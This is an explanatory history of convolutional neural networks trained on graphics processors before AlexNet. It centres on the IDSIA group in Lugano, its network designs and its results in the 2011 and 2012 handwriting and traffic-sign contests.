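# GPU-trained convolutional networks before AlexNet, and whether deep learning's breakthrough would have come anyway

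## Image recognition, convolutional networks and graphics processors before 2011

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program for recognising images. It slides small sets of learned numbers across a picture, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in the picture. A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip designed to draw three-dimensional scenes on a screen, and it runs thousands of small calculations at once. In 2011 and 2012 a group at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, won several image-recognition contests with CNNs it had trained on GPUs. In September 2012 AlexNet, a CNN that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. People usually credit AlexNet with starting the era of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Raschka's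 *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* cites the Lugano group and others before it to correct the common belief that AlexNet was the first CNN trained successfully on a GPU.

This history raises two separate questions. One is whether the breakthrough would still have come within a few years if any one of these groups had never existed. The other is whether somebody could have forecast it, with a rough date, from what was known beforehand. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. If five laboratories are each about to make a discovery, losing one hardly matters, yet outsiders may have no idea that anything is coming. If a lone laboratory publishes a plan that nobody else would carry out, the result is easy to predict but depends entirely on that laboratory.

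### How a program sorts images

A computer stores a grey picture as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness, and a colour picture as three such grids. A classifier is a program that turns those numbers into one label from a fixed list. It works through a training set, a collection of correctly labelled images, and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, so its programmer does not have to describe what a cat or a seven looks like.

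The programmer then runs it on a test set of images that were not used in training. The error rate is the share of these images that it labels wrongly. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so an error rate of 1% means 100 misread digits.

The test set has to be separate because a program can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones. Uetz and Behnke (2009), in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*, trained a network on 40,000 image cut-outs from natural scenes, half of them showing people, cars, trees and other everyday objects. The network misclassified 3.77% of the training images and 16.27% of the test images.

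Before 2011, the standard method of image recognition had two stages. First, a fixed procedure reduced the image to a list of features, which were measurements that a researcher had chosen by hand. A typical procedure divided the image into small cells, found the direction in which brightness changed at each pixel, and counted the pixels in each cell that had a vertical edge, a horizontal edge, or an edge at an angle in between. The counts from all the cells were joined into one list that described the image. Second, a simple classifier learned how much weight to give each count. This was often a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin.

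When the feature extractor is separate from the classifier, a good one is hard to find because it takes no part in the training and so cannot adapt to what the classifier learns, as Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010) explain in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. Uetz and Behnke add that the optimisation inside a support vector machine can limit the size of the training set it can handle, whereas neural networks cope better as the number of examples grows.

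### A convolutional network in miniature

A CNN learns its own features. The picture below is five pixels square and shows a bright block in the upper right. Dark pixels are 0 and bright pixels are 1. The filter is a set of four weights.

```
picture         filter     filter responses    after max-pooling

0 0 1 1 1       -1  1      0 2 0 0             2 0
0 0 1 1 1       -1  1      0 2 0 0             1 0
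0 0 1 1 1                  0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                  0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The program lays the filter over the top left corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. All four pixels there are 0, so the response is 0. When the filter moves one step to the right, it covers two dark pixels on the left and two bright ones on the right, and the response is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. Repeating this at all 16 positions gives the map of responses, with high values wherever the picture changes from dark to bright from left to right. In a real network, the program also adds a constant to each response and passes the sum through a function that levels off at large values.

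Max-pooling then divides the map into two-by-two squares and keeps the largest number in each, which shrinks the map to a quarter of its size. It also makes exact position matter less. If the bright block reached one pixel further left, the pooled result would be the same, but if it ended one pixel further right, the high values would cross into the neighbouring squares and change the result. Older CNNs took the average instead of the maximum. In 2010, Dominik Scherer and colleagues at the University of Bonn found that taking the maximum can speed up training and improve results on new images. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), the Lugano group's first report on its GPU-trained CNNs, cites that finding.

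A working network has dozens or hundreds of filters in a layer, each producing its own map, and the filters of the next layer take those maps as input instead of the picture. The network can therefore combine edges into corners, and corners into parts of objects. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes every output of the layer below as input, and they produce one score for each class.

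The weights start out random, and backpropagation corrects them. Suppose the right label for the picture above is "corner" and the network gives that class a score of 0.3 instead of 1. The program works backwards from this error, layer by layer, and calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would change it. If the four pooled numbers feed the score directly, a slight increase in the weight attached to the 2 changes the error twice as much as the same increase in the weight attached to the 1, and the weights attached to the zeros have no effect for this picture. Below the pooling stage, the correction reaches only the largest response in each square. The program adds up the corrections to each filter weight from all the positions where the filter was applied. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and takes the next image.

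### From the neocognitron to cheque readers

The layered design goes back to Kunihiko Fukushima of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that acquired its pattern detectors by "learning without a teacher", meaning from unlabelled images. In a computer simulation, each unit of the last layer came to respond to only one pattern, and Fukushima reported that the response was not affected by the pattern's position or by small changes in its shape or size.

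In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten ZIP codes. A system from the same group a year earlier had still used hand-designed filters. The 1989 network had 9,760 adjustable weights, and training it on 7,291 digits took three days on a Sun workstation. From 1996, the company NCR installed bank machines that read cheques with a descendant of this network, and by 2001 they were reading an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all those written in the United States.

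By the late 1990s, CNNs were a commercial success on small grey images of characters. Scherer and Behnke wrote in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (2009) that whether CNNs would work on photographs remained "a largely unexplored question" because of the computing time required.

### Why training was slow

A filter has few weights but uses each of them at every position in the image. In one digit-reading CNN from 2006, the convolutional layers held 6,430 of the network's 133,780 weights, according to a summary by the programming site OpenGenus, yet the network ran about three times slower than a fully connected one of similar size. Krizhevsky's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (2009) reports that convolution took 90% of the training time in a small CNN he wrote.

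Ordinary processors also ran convolutions inefficiently. A simple convolution program has short loops nested four deep and spends much of its time managing them. It reads the image by both rows and columns, but memory stores the image by rows, so the processor repeatedly has to fetch numbers from outside its fast local memory.

Larger images took much longer to process. Strigl and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps of a version of LeCun's 1998 network. A straightforward program on an ordinary processor took 3.7 seconds with images of 32 by 32 pixels and 116 seconds with images of 104 by 104 pixels. One of the largest networks that Scherer and Behnke tested, with images of 512 by 512 pixels, took 3.75 seconds per image. In another experiment, they went through a training set of 24,300 images 360 times, which would have taken about 380 days at that speed.

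Researchers cannot work out from theory how many layers or filters to use. Strigl and colleagues note that only testing can settle such choices, so shorter training often leads to better results because researchers can make more attempts.

### Why a graphics processor suits the work

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, gave the basic reason. Each unit of a network multiplies a list of inputs by a list of weights and adds up the products. If W is a table with one row of weights per unit, and X a table with one column per input image, then a whole layer's output for a whole batch of images is

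R = σ(WX + B),

where B holds the added constants and σ is the flattening curve. Every entry of R depends on one row of W and one column of X and on no other entry, so a chip with many small processors can compute them all side by side.

Convolution can also be rearranged into a matrix multiplication. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, "unrolled" it by copying each patch of the image into a row of a large table. In the miniature example, the 16 patches become 16 rows of four numbers, and one multiplication by the four filter weights yields all 16 responses. The copying wastes memory, since 25 pixels turn into 64 entries, but matrix multiplication is the operation that chip makers and programmers have tuned most.

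Early users had to write this arithmetic as drawing commands. Oh and Jung stored their two tables as textures, which normally hold surface patterns in computer graphics, and had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. The "colour" of each pixel was one entry of the product. Such calculations became much easier to program with CUDA, a language close to C that Nvidia offered for its chips from the 2006 generation onwards.

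Price also mattered. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard reported in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that they had seen several projects with special-purpose learning hardware fail because the machines were expensive, poorly documented and soon obsolete. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and gamers paid for its development. The three researchers went through the main learning methods of the day and found neural networks suitable for the GPU, but rejected support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search because these needed too much access to memory. They also observed that GPUs were improving faster than ordinary processors and concluded that the GPUs' advantage would grow with each generation of cards. This forecast was published seven years before AlexNet, though it concerned only speed and did not mention recognising photographs.

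### The first GPU programs, 2004 to 2010

| Work | What ran on the GPU | Stated speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Small fully connected network, finished recognition only | about 20 times | processor alone |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Fully connected network, training and recognition | over 3 times | 3 GHz Pentium 4 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | CNN, training and recognition | 3.1 to 4.1 times | plain processor code |
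| Krizhevsky, 2009 | CNN, figure for the convolutions only | 125 to 150 times | 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo |
| Uetz and Behnke, 2009 | CNN-like network without shared filters, training | 7.7 to 82 times | one core, no manual tuning |
| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | CNN, training | 95 to 115 times | one core |
| Strigl and colleagues, 2010 | CNNs of any layout, training | 2 to 24 times | plain and tuned processor code |

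The differences in the last column account for much of the spread. Chellapilla and colleagues sped up their code 2.4 to 3.0 times on the ordinary processor by unrolling the convolutions and using a good matrix library, so little of their fourfold speedup came from the graphics card. Strigl and colleagues also tuned their processor code, using Intel's libraries, which reduced the GPU's advantage on their largest images from 24 times to about 8.

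Their hardware figures support the same conclusion. The card could perform at most 1,011 billion operations a second and the processor 90 billion, a ratio of about 11. A hundredfold gain on chips like these is possible only if the processor is running far below its capacity, as it does when a program uses one of its four cores. But the GPU code of Strigl and colleagues also had inefficiencies, and its lead was still growing with image size. In 2009 and 2010, GPU programs seem to have been roughly ten times as fast as equally well-tuned processor programs. Few research groups tuned their processor code that carefully, so for most the practical difference was larger.

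Faster computation had begun to improve recognition results before the Lugano group entered the field. Uetz and Behnke reached an error rate of 2.87% on NORB, a test with stereo pictures of toys, and believed this was the best result so far. Raschka, following the Lugano group's own description, calls the GPU programs before 2011 mostly hard-coded and less flexible. This is true of the 2006 program, which handled only one network layout, but it is hard to reconcile with the work of Strigl and colleagues, who wrote their library for arbitrary CNNs and published the source code.

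### The Lugano group

IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is in the town of Manno, outside Lugano. The Dalle Molle Foundation set it up in 1988, and the University of Lugano and the University of Applied Sciences of Southern Switzerland run it jointly. Five of its researchers wrote the January 2011 report: Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci, Luca Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber later called their network DanNet, after Cireşan, but the report does not use that name.

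All of them but Masci had published a paper in 2010 on a large, deep network without convolution, which misclassified only 0.35% of the MNIST test digits. Cireşan and colleagues bought the newest gaming cards for their CNNs and reported that one pass through the images with their largest network took 35 minutes on a GPU, compared with more than 35 hours on an ordinary processor.

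## How the Lugano group's network worked and was trained

### Large plain networks for handwritten digits

The Lugano group's work on GPUs began with plain networks, which had no convolution. Every layer was fully connected, so the design didn't encode which pixels were neighbours. By 2010 the best results on the MNIST digits came from more complicated methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether the complications were necessary.

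Researchers had good reason to avoid plain networks with many layers. Backpropagation calculates the correction for a low layer by multiplying factors from all the layers above it. When most of these factors are below one, the correction shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and the lowest layers hardly learn. CNNs had partly escaped this problem because they reuse their weights and so have few to train. Other groups relied on unsupervised pre-training, in which they first trained each layer in turn on unlabelled images, then trained the whole network on labelled ones. The Lugano group suspected that deep plain networks simply needed more training than anyone had been able to give them.

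Cireşan wrote the GPU code and ran the experiments on a computer with 3 GB of memory and one GTX 280 graphics card. He trained five networks, which differed in the number and size of their hidden layers (the layers between the input and the final scores).

| Hidden layers | Units in each | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 0.49% | 23.4 hours |
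| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 0.46% | 44.2 hours |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 0.41% | 66.7 hours |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 0.35% | 114.5 hours |
| 9 | 1,000 each | 8.86 million | 0.44% | 107.7 hours |

The graphics card trained these networks about 40 times faster than the computer's CPU. At that ratio, training the best network on the CPU would have taken roughly half a year instead of five days.

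The group changed the training images before every pass, so the network rarely received the same image twice. This was meant to keep its 12 million weights from overfitting the 60,000 training digits. The program rotated, stretched and slanted each digit by a random amount. It then warped the digit to imitate the wobble of a writing hand, shifting pixels in random directions but smoothing the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together. Most digits could turn by up to 15 degrees, but ones and sevens by only up to 7.5, because they look alike.

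The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, and its second choice was correct for 30 of those. The previous record was 39 errors, from a pre-trained CNN. Cireşan and colleagues called their result significantly better, but a gap of four digits is too small to support that claim. Even if the earlier network had also misread all 35 of those digits, chance alone would produce such a one-sided difference one time in eight. Their argument about pre-training required only that a network starting from random weights and trained by ordinary backpropagation match a pre-trained one, and theirs did at least that. They conceded that pre-training looked promising for small training sets, whereas their own network had an endless supply of distorted MNIST digits.

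The group concluded more broadly that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They wrote that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. The experiment fits this view fairly well, since backpropagation was decades old and the elastic warping came from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and colleagues. Until then, no cheap machine had been fast enough to apply both to a large network.

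### The convolutional design of 2011

In January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues carried the same way of training over to CNNs. Their program let the user choose the number of layers, the number of maps in each, the size of the filters and the number of pixels that a filter skips between one position and the next. If a filter K pixels wide slides across a map M pixels wide and skips S pixels each time, the new map has the width

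(M − K) / (S + 1) + 1.

A filter of width 5 that skips one pixel between positions on a map of width 29 produces a map of width (29 − 5)/2 + 1 = 13. The user could add a max-pooling layer after a convolutional layer, and the group considered max-pooling the biggest difference between its design and LeCun's 1998 network.

For a unit whose weighted inputs add up to a, the levelling-off function was

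y = 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666 a),

which the group took from LeCun's 1998 work. The output stays between −1.7159 and 1.7159 and is almost exactly 1 when a is 1. The slope of the curve is about 1.14 at a = 0 but only about 0.08 at a = 3. Since backpropagation multiplies by this slope in every layer, a unit with a large sum passes almost no correction on to the layers below. AlexNet used a function that does not flatten for positive sums.

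The program corrected the weights after every image, so one pass through MNIST meant 60,000 rounds of corrections. The corrections started out relatively large and shrank by a constant factor after each pass. For the digits, the group again distorted the training images anew for each pass, and now also shifted them horizontally and vertically.

### A worked example: the traffic-sign network

The Lugano group entered a network in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a 2011 contest with 43 classes of road sign. *Man vs. Computer*, a paper by the contest's organisers (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), lists the network's layers. The group cropped each sign from its photograph and resized it to 48 by 48 pixels, keeping all three colour channels.

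| Layer | Operation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | 3 maps of 48 × 48 | |
| 1 | convolution, 7 × 7 filters | 100 maps of 42 × 42 | 3 × 100 × 49 = 14,700 |
| 2 | max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 100 maps of 21 × 21 | none |
| 3 | convolution, 4 × 4 filters | 150 maps of 18 × 18 | 100 × 150 × 16 = 240,000 |
| 4 | max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 150 maps of 9 × 9 | none |
| 5 | convolution, 4 × 4 filters | 250 maps of 6 × 6 | 150 × 250 × 16 = 600,000 |
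| 6 | max-pooling, 2 × 2 | 250 maps of 3 × 3 | none |
| 7 | fully connected | 300 units | 250 × 9 × 300 = 675,000 |
| 8 | fully connected | 43 units | 300 × 43 = 12,900 |

If the filter skips no positions, a convolution reduces the image's width by one less than the filter's width, so a filter 7 pixels wide reduces a width of 48 to 42. Each pooling layer halves the remaining width. By layer 6 the image has shrunk to nine positions, but the network now holds 250 different measurements at each.

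The network has 1,542,600 weights and 843 biases. These totals are calculated from the organisers' table, assuming that every map in a convolutional layer takes input from all the maps in the layer below. In its MNIST networks, the group left out some of these connections at random to save time. If it did so here too, the true number of weights is lower.

On the same assumption, one image requires about 126 million multiplications. The two fully connected layers hold 45% of the weights but account for only about 0.5% of the multiplications. Layer 3, whose filters are applied at 324 positions, accounts for more than 60%.

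### Dividing the work among GPU threads

A GPU program consists of many threads that carry out the same instructions on different numbers. Threads are grouped into blocks, and on the group's GTX 480 cards a block could hold at most 1,024 threads. Cireşan and colleagues gave each map its own block and each unit in the map its own thread. If a map had more than 1,024 units, they gave each row its own block instead, so a map of 42 by 42 units took 42 blocks. Each thread computed its unit's output from all the connected maps in the layer below and wrote it to memory.

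The weights changed after every image, so the program could not process several images in parallel. It could only parallelize the work within a single image, which helps to explain why small networks left much of the GPU idle.

Backpropagation was harder to divide up. The program has to calculate an error signal for every unit, which is how much the network's error would change if the unit's sum rose slightly. A unit's signal depends on the signals of all the units it feeds in the layer above. One solution, which the group called "pushing", is to give each upper unit a thread that adds the unit's share to the signal of every lower unit that fed it. But neighbouring upper units cover overlapping patches, so several threads may have to change the same number in memory at the same moment. If one thread is adding 2 to a 5 while another is adding 3, and both read the 5 before either writes its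 result, the memory ends up holding 7 or 8 instead of 10.

A programmer can make the threads take turns, but then much of the work no longer runs in parallel. Each thread can instead store its share separately for a second program to add up, but this requires far more reading and writing. The group gave each *lower* unit its own thread, which "pulled" in the signals from all the upper units that the lower unit fed, added them up and wrote the total once. Many threads can safely read the same number at the same time, so none of them had to wait.

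The drawback of pulling is that each thread must first find the right upper units. If positions are counted from 0, a lower unit at position i feeds the upper units x for which

max(⌈(i − K + 1)/(S + 1)⌉, 0) ≤ x ≤ min(⌊i/(S + 1)⌋, M − 1).

Here M is the width of the upper map, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding up and down. In the earlier example, with a filter of width 5 and one pixel skipped, the lower unit at position 10 feeds upper units 3, 4 and 5, while the unit at position 11 feeds only 4 and 5. In the last step, the program changed the weights, using one thread for each filter weight.

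The group's GPU program ran over 10 times as fast as a compiler-optimised CPU program on small networks and over 60 times as fast on the largest. The larger figure is probably higher than the GPU's true advantage, because compilers rarely optimise CPU code as well as the specialised libraries that Strigl and colleagues had used.

Some of the speed came from Nvidia's hardware. Simply moving the program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made it two to three times faster. The GTX 480 had a new cache, a fast memory that automatically stores recently used numbers, which let the group skip much of the manual tuning that older cards had required. Any other laboratory that bought the card would have had the same benefit.

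### Results on three benchmarks

The January 2011 report covers three sets of images. For each network, Cireşan and colleagues chose the version that made the fewest errors on the undistorted training images and then ran it on the test set. On MNIST, their deepest network had seven hidden layers and an error rate of 0.35%. If they had chosen the version with the lowest test error, they could have claimed 0.27%. They listed both figures but used 0.35% as the result.

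Their plain network had reached the same error rate the year before, so convolution had not improved accuracy on digits, but it had required far fewer weights. The deeper CNNs also needed fewer passes through the training data to reach low error rates. After one, three and seventeen passes, the network with seven hidden layers had error rates of 2.42%, 0.97% and 0.48%, compared with 4.71%, 1.58% and 0.68% for one with four. The deeper network also had more maps in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

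The result on NORB, the test with stereo pictures of toys, was less favorable. The group used a network with two convolutional layers of 300 and 500 maps and trained it 50 or 100 times under each of four conditions, starting from different random weights each time.

| Random shifts of up to 5% | Fixed contrast filters | Mean test error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.86% | 50 |
| yes | no | 4.71% | 50 |
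| no | yes | 3.94% | 50 |
| yes | yes | 2.53% | 100 |

Only the last version beat Uetz and Behnke's error rate of 2.87%, and it relied on hand-chosen filters that brought out differences in brightness. This seems hard to reconcile with the group's opening claim that its feature extractors were "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired". The group acknowledged that NORB was unusual. With only five toys per class to learn from, the networks learned quickly but generalised badly, and on the other two benchmarks such filters helped little or not at all. Individual runs of the best version ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so a single run could have missed the record. At about five passes per run, the 100 runs would have taken about 12 days on one graphics card. They would have taken about two years on an ordinary processor, based on the group's figure of a 60-fold speedup.

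CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include birds, planes, cats and dogs. The network misclassified 28.87% of the test images without random shifts and 20.26% with shifts of up to 5%. The group then tested whether a larger network would do better.

| Maps per layer | Mean test error and standard deviation | Runs | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
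| 100 | 20.26% ± 0.21 | 11 | 111 seconds |
| 200 | 19.90% ± 0.16 | 5 | 248 seconds |
| 300 | 19.51% ± 0.18 | 5 | 532 seconds |
| 400 | 19.54% ± 0.16 | 5 | 875 seconds |

The error stopped falling between 300 and 400 maps. Tripling the number of maps had cut the error by three quarters of a percentage point, while shifting the training images by a pixel or two had cut it by more than eight points. The training images evidently lacked variety, and making the network larger could not make up for that.

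The 19.51% error rate on CIFAR-10 was a record by a narrow margin. Adam Coates and colleagues had reached 20.40% in 2010 in a study of networks with a single layer of features learned without labels, and in 2011 Coates and Andrew Ng reported 18.50%. CIFAR-10 results during 2011 showed no clear sign that deep networks on GPUs were about to outperform other methods. Later that year Cireşan, Meier and colleagues published the same three error rates in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

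### Committees of networks

The group next improved its results by combining networks into a committee, which runs several separately trained networks on the same image and averages their outputs for each class. Suppose one network gives a badly written 4 a score of 0.4 for "4" and 0.6 for "9", while two others give "4" scores of 0.7 and 0.8. The average for "4" is 0.63, so the committee classifies the digit correctly. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, so they need to differ from one another.

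In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) tested ways to make the networks in a committee differ. They first trained seven small plain networks on the same distorted digits, varying only the random starting weights. The networks' average error rate was 0.69%, and the committee's was 0.56%. The researchers then squeezed or stretched the digits to a different width for each network. The networks' average error rate hardly changed, at 0.67%, but the committee's fell to 0.43%. With seven large networks of the 2010 type, the same method gave an error rate of 0.31%.

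A year later, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) applied the idea to CNNs in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, calling each member a column. The table below uses a version of NORB with cluttered backgrounds, which is harder than the one used in 2011, so its NORB error rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Networks | Average of single networks | Committee | Best result by others |
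|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 0.44% | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 17.42% | 11.21% | 18.50% |
| NORB, jittered and cluttered | 4 | 3.40% | 2.70% | 5.00% |

Cireşan and colleagues stated that committees lower the error rate by 30 to 40%. Their tables show a wider range, from 21% on NORB to 48% on MNIST. To check whether the gain on MNIST came just from having more versions of each digit, they trained one network on all seven widths at once. It misclassified 0.52% of the test digits, more than the average member of the committee. A committee of 60 networks did no better than one of 35.

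The single networks had also improved on CIFAR-10. Four networks trained on the original colour images averaged 15.91% error, still with 300 maps per layer. The group attributed about three points of the improvement over its earlier networks to stronger distortions, which now included rotation, scaling and larger shifts. The more varied images reduced the error below the level at which adding maps had stopped helping.

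The 2012 paper also includes a test much closer in scale to ImageNet. The group trained a network on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, nearly four times as many classes as in the ImageNet contest. The network misclassified 6.5% of the test characters, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. One training pass took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and the group estimated that the whole training would have taken more than a year without one. But the images were small and showed single characters on a plain background, so the result did not show whether such a network could classify large photographs.

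In the paper, the group repeated its claim about pre-training in a milder form, saying that the networks did not need it if they had enough labelled images. The group did not deny that pre-training might sometimes help, "especially for small datasets". The CIFAR-10 result supports this claim better than the digit results did, because the fully supervised networks won by a wide margin on CIFAR-10.

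Committees also suited the hardware, since separate networks can train on separate GPUs without exchanging data. In an interview for NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*, Cireşan said his code ran on one GPU and that he trained several networks in parallel. Training took between two hours and four weeks, depending on the problem.

For the traffic signs, the group trained five networks on the original images and five on each of four versions with adjusted contrast. *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2012) reported that the 25 networks together recognised 99.46% of the test signs. Accounts of the training time differ. Stallkamp and colleagues gave about two hours per network and 50 hours in total, whereas Cireşan and colleagues gave 37 hours on four GPUs, which is almost six hours per network if all four cards ran throughout. On either figure,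 a laboratory with a few gaming cards could repeat the work within a week.

MNIST left little room for improvement after 2012. The committee's 23 remaining errors included broken digits and wrong labels, and an older estimate of the human error rate was about 0.2%. The traffic-sign result stood for some years. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which ran the benchmark, kept a public leaderboard open for new entries, and *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) still lists 99.46% as the highest accuracy among earlier systems.

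## The contest results of 2011 and 2012 as the organisers recorded them

The Lugano group scored its own networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test labels are public. Contests give stronger evidence because the organisers withhold the test labels, all teams face the same images, and each rival enters its best method instead of being represented by a result from an older paper. The group's record consists of four contests in 2011 and 2012, on Chinese characters, German road signs, brain tissue and tumour tissue.

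### Chinese handwriting

The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran competitions in reading handwritten Chinese in 2010, 2011 and 2013. The 2011 competition was part of ICDAR, a document analysis conference held from 18 to 21 September. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2011) report in *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* that eight groups submitted 25 systems. The organisers released large databases for training and tested the systems on unpublished handwriting.

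The four tasks covered single characters and running text, each in an offline version, in which the program receives an image of the finished writing, and an online version, in which it receives the recorded path of the pen. Running text was harder because the program also had to find where one character ended and the next began. The best offline system got 77.26% of the characters right in running text, compared with 92.18% for single characters.

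For single characters, the programs had to tell apart 3,755 different characters written by 60 people whose handwriting was not in the training data. The usual approach was an elaborate version of the two-stage method. *Online and Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition* (Zhang, Bengio and Liu, 2016) describes how a program first evened out the character's shape and sorted its strokes by direction into eight maps. It then blurred each map and sampled it at 64 points, which gave the classifier 512 numbers. All the systems in the 2010 competition had used traditional methods.

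IDSIA won the offline task with 92.18%, ahead of a group from Hong Kong with 91.87%. If each of the 60 writers wrote each character once, the test set had about 225,000 characters and the lead was about 700, or 12 per writer. That lead is too large to come from luck with individual characters. But each writer's characters share a style, and the totals do not show whether IDSIA was ahead on most writers or did much better on a few.

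IDSIA came fourth of five groups in the online task. It got 93.06% of the characters right, while the winner, the French company Vision Objects, got 95.77%, so IDSIA made about 1.6 times as many errors. The path of the pen contains the order and direction of the strokes, which an image of the finished character lacks. A network designed for images has no obvious way to use this information, which may explain the weaker result.

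At the 2013 competition, CNNs from outside Lugano won both single-character tasks. Fujitsu's research centre won the offline task by combining the votes of four networks, and the University of Warwick won the online task.

### The traffic-sign data and the online stage

The organisers of GTSRB, the traffic-sign benchmark, filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in March, October and November 2010. They labelled more than 130,000 images of 2,416 physical signs. A slow-moving car records many nearly identical frames of a sign, so they kept 30 evenly spaced images of each sign. They dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine signs. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. The smallest images were 15 pixels wide.

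The organisers used half of the images for training and a quarter for each of two test sets, and kept all 30 images of each physical sign in the same set. Otherwise a program could have recognised a test image because its training images showed the same sign against the same background. The organisers could not tell whether the researchers in some earlier studies of traffic-sign recognition had taken this precaution.

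The contest had two stages. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes the first, which took place online and attracted more than 20 teams. The teams had the training images for seven weeks and the test images for three days. They uploaded their answers to a website and immediately saw their scores on a public leaderboard.

The organisers acknowledged two weaknesses in this arrangement. A team could have labelled the test images by hand within the three days. Entries were also unlimited at first, and some teams submitted many slightly different versions of one program to the leaderboard. A team that keeps the best of many versions is partly fitting its program to the test set. The organisers introduced a limit of ten entries during the contest and afterwards recommended three to five.

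| Online stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| IDSIA | 98.98% |
| New York University | 98.97% |
| Human volunteers | 98.81% |
| University of Leuven, best entry | 97.88% |
| University of Melbourne and NICTA | 96.87% |

IDSIA finished ahead of New York University by about one image in a test set of just over 12,500, which is effectively a tie. IDSIA's winning entry averaged a CNN with a small non-convolutional network trained on hand-designed features supplied by the organisers, the counts of edge directions described earlier. The New York entry, by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun, used only a CNN.

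### The traffic-sign final

The final took place at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in San Jose, California, which ran from 31 July to 5 August 2011. Any team could enter, even if it had not taken part in the first stage. The organisers used 12,630 unpublished images to check the online results and prevent cheating, and the finalists could train on all the other 39,210 images. In the table below, the percentages come from Stallkamp and colleagues, and the approximate numbers of errors are calculated from them.

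| Final | Correct | Images wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of CNNs | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | 147 |
| New York University, one CNN | 98.31% | 213 |
| CAOR, random forest | 96.14% | 488 |
| Organisers' linear classifier | 95.68% | 546 |

CAOR's random forest was a collection of 500 decision trees that voted on the answer. Both it and the organisers' linear classifier used hand-designed features. The organisers found it striking how well the linear classifier did, since it was one of the simplest methods available.

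IDSIA's lead over New York had grown from about one image to about 145. IDSIA had replaced its plain network with a committee of 25 CNNs. The New York group's method had inspired one of the committee's four contrast adjustments. Sermanet and LeCun had switched from colour to grey images and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels, so their network received less image information than IDSIA's networks did. Their network did worst on the signs that end a restriction, with 94.44% correct. IDSIA's entry was better by a wide margin, but it was a committee competing against a single network, so the result does not show how much of the margin came from averaging.

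### How the organisers measured human performance

The organisers ran two experiments with people. In the first, 32 volunteers each classified about 400 randomly chosen test images, so that together they saw every image once. They saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, then clicked one of 43 buttons. Their combined score was 98.84%.

Some volunteers may have received harder images than others, so the second experiment used one person for the whole test set. Eight people first classified the same 500 images. The best of them then classified all 12,630, over several sessions to limit fatigue, and scored 99.22%.

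Thirty-six people had done a similar test for the online stage, but the program moved on as soon as they clicked, and some reported accidental double clicks. The organisers planned to correct this for the final. The average human score was almost the same in both stages, 98.81% and 98.84%, although the images were different.

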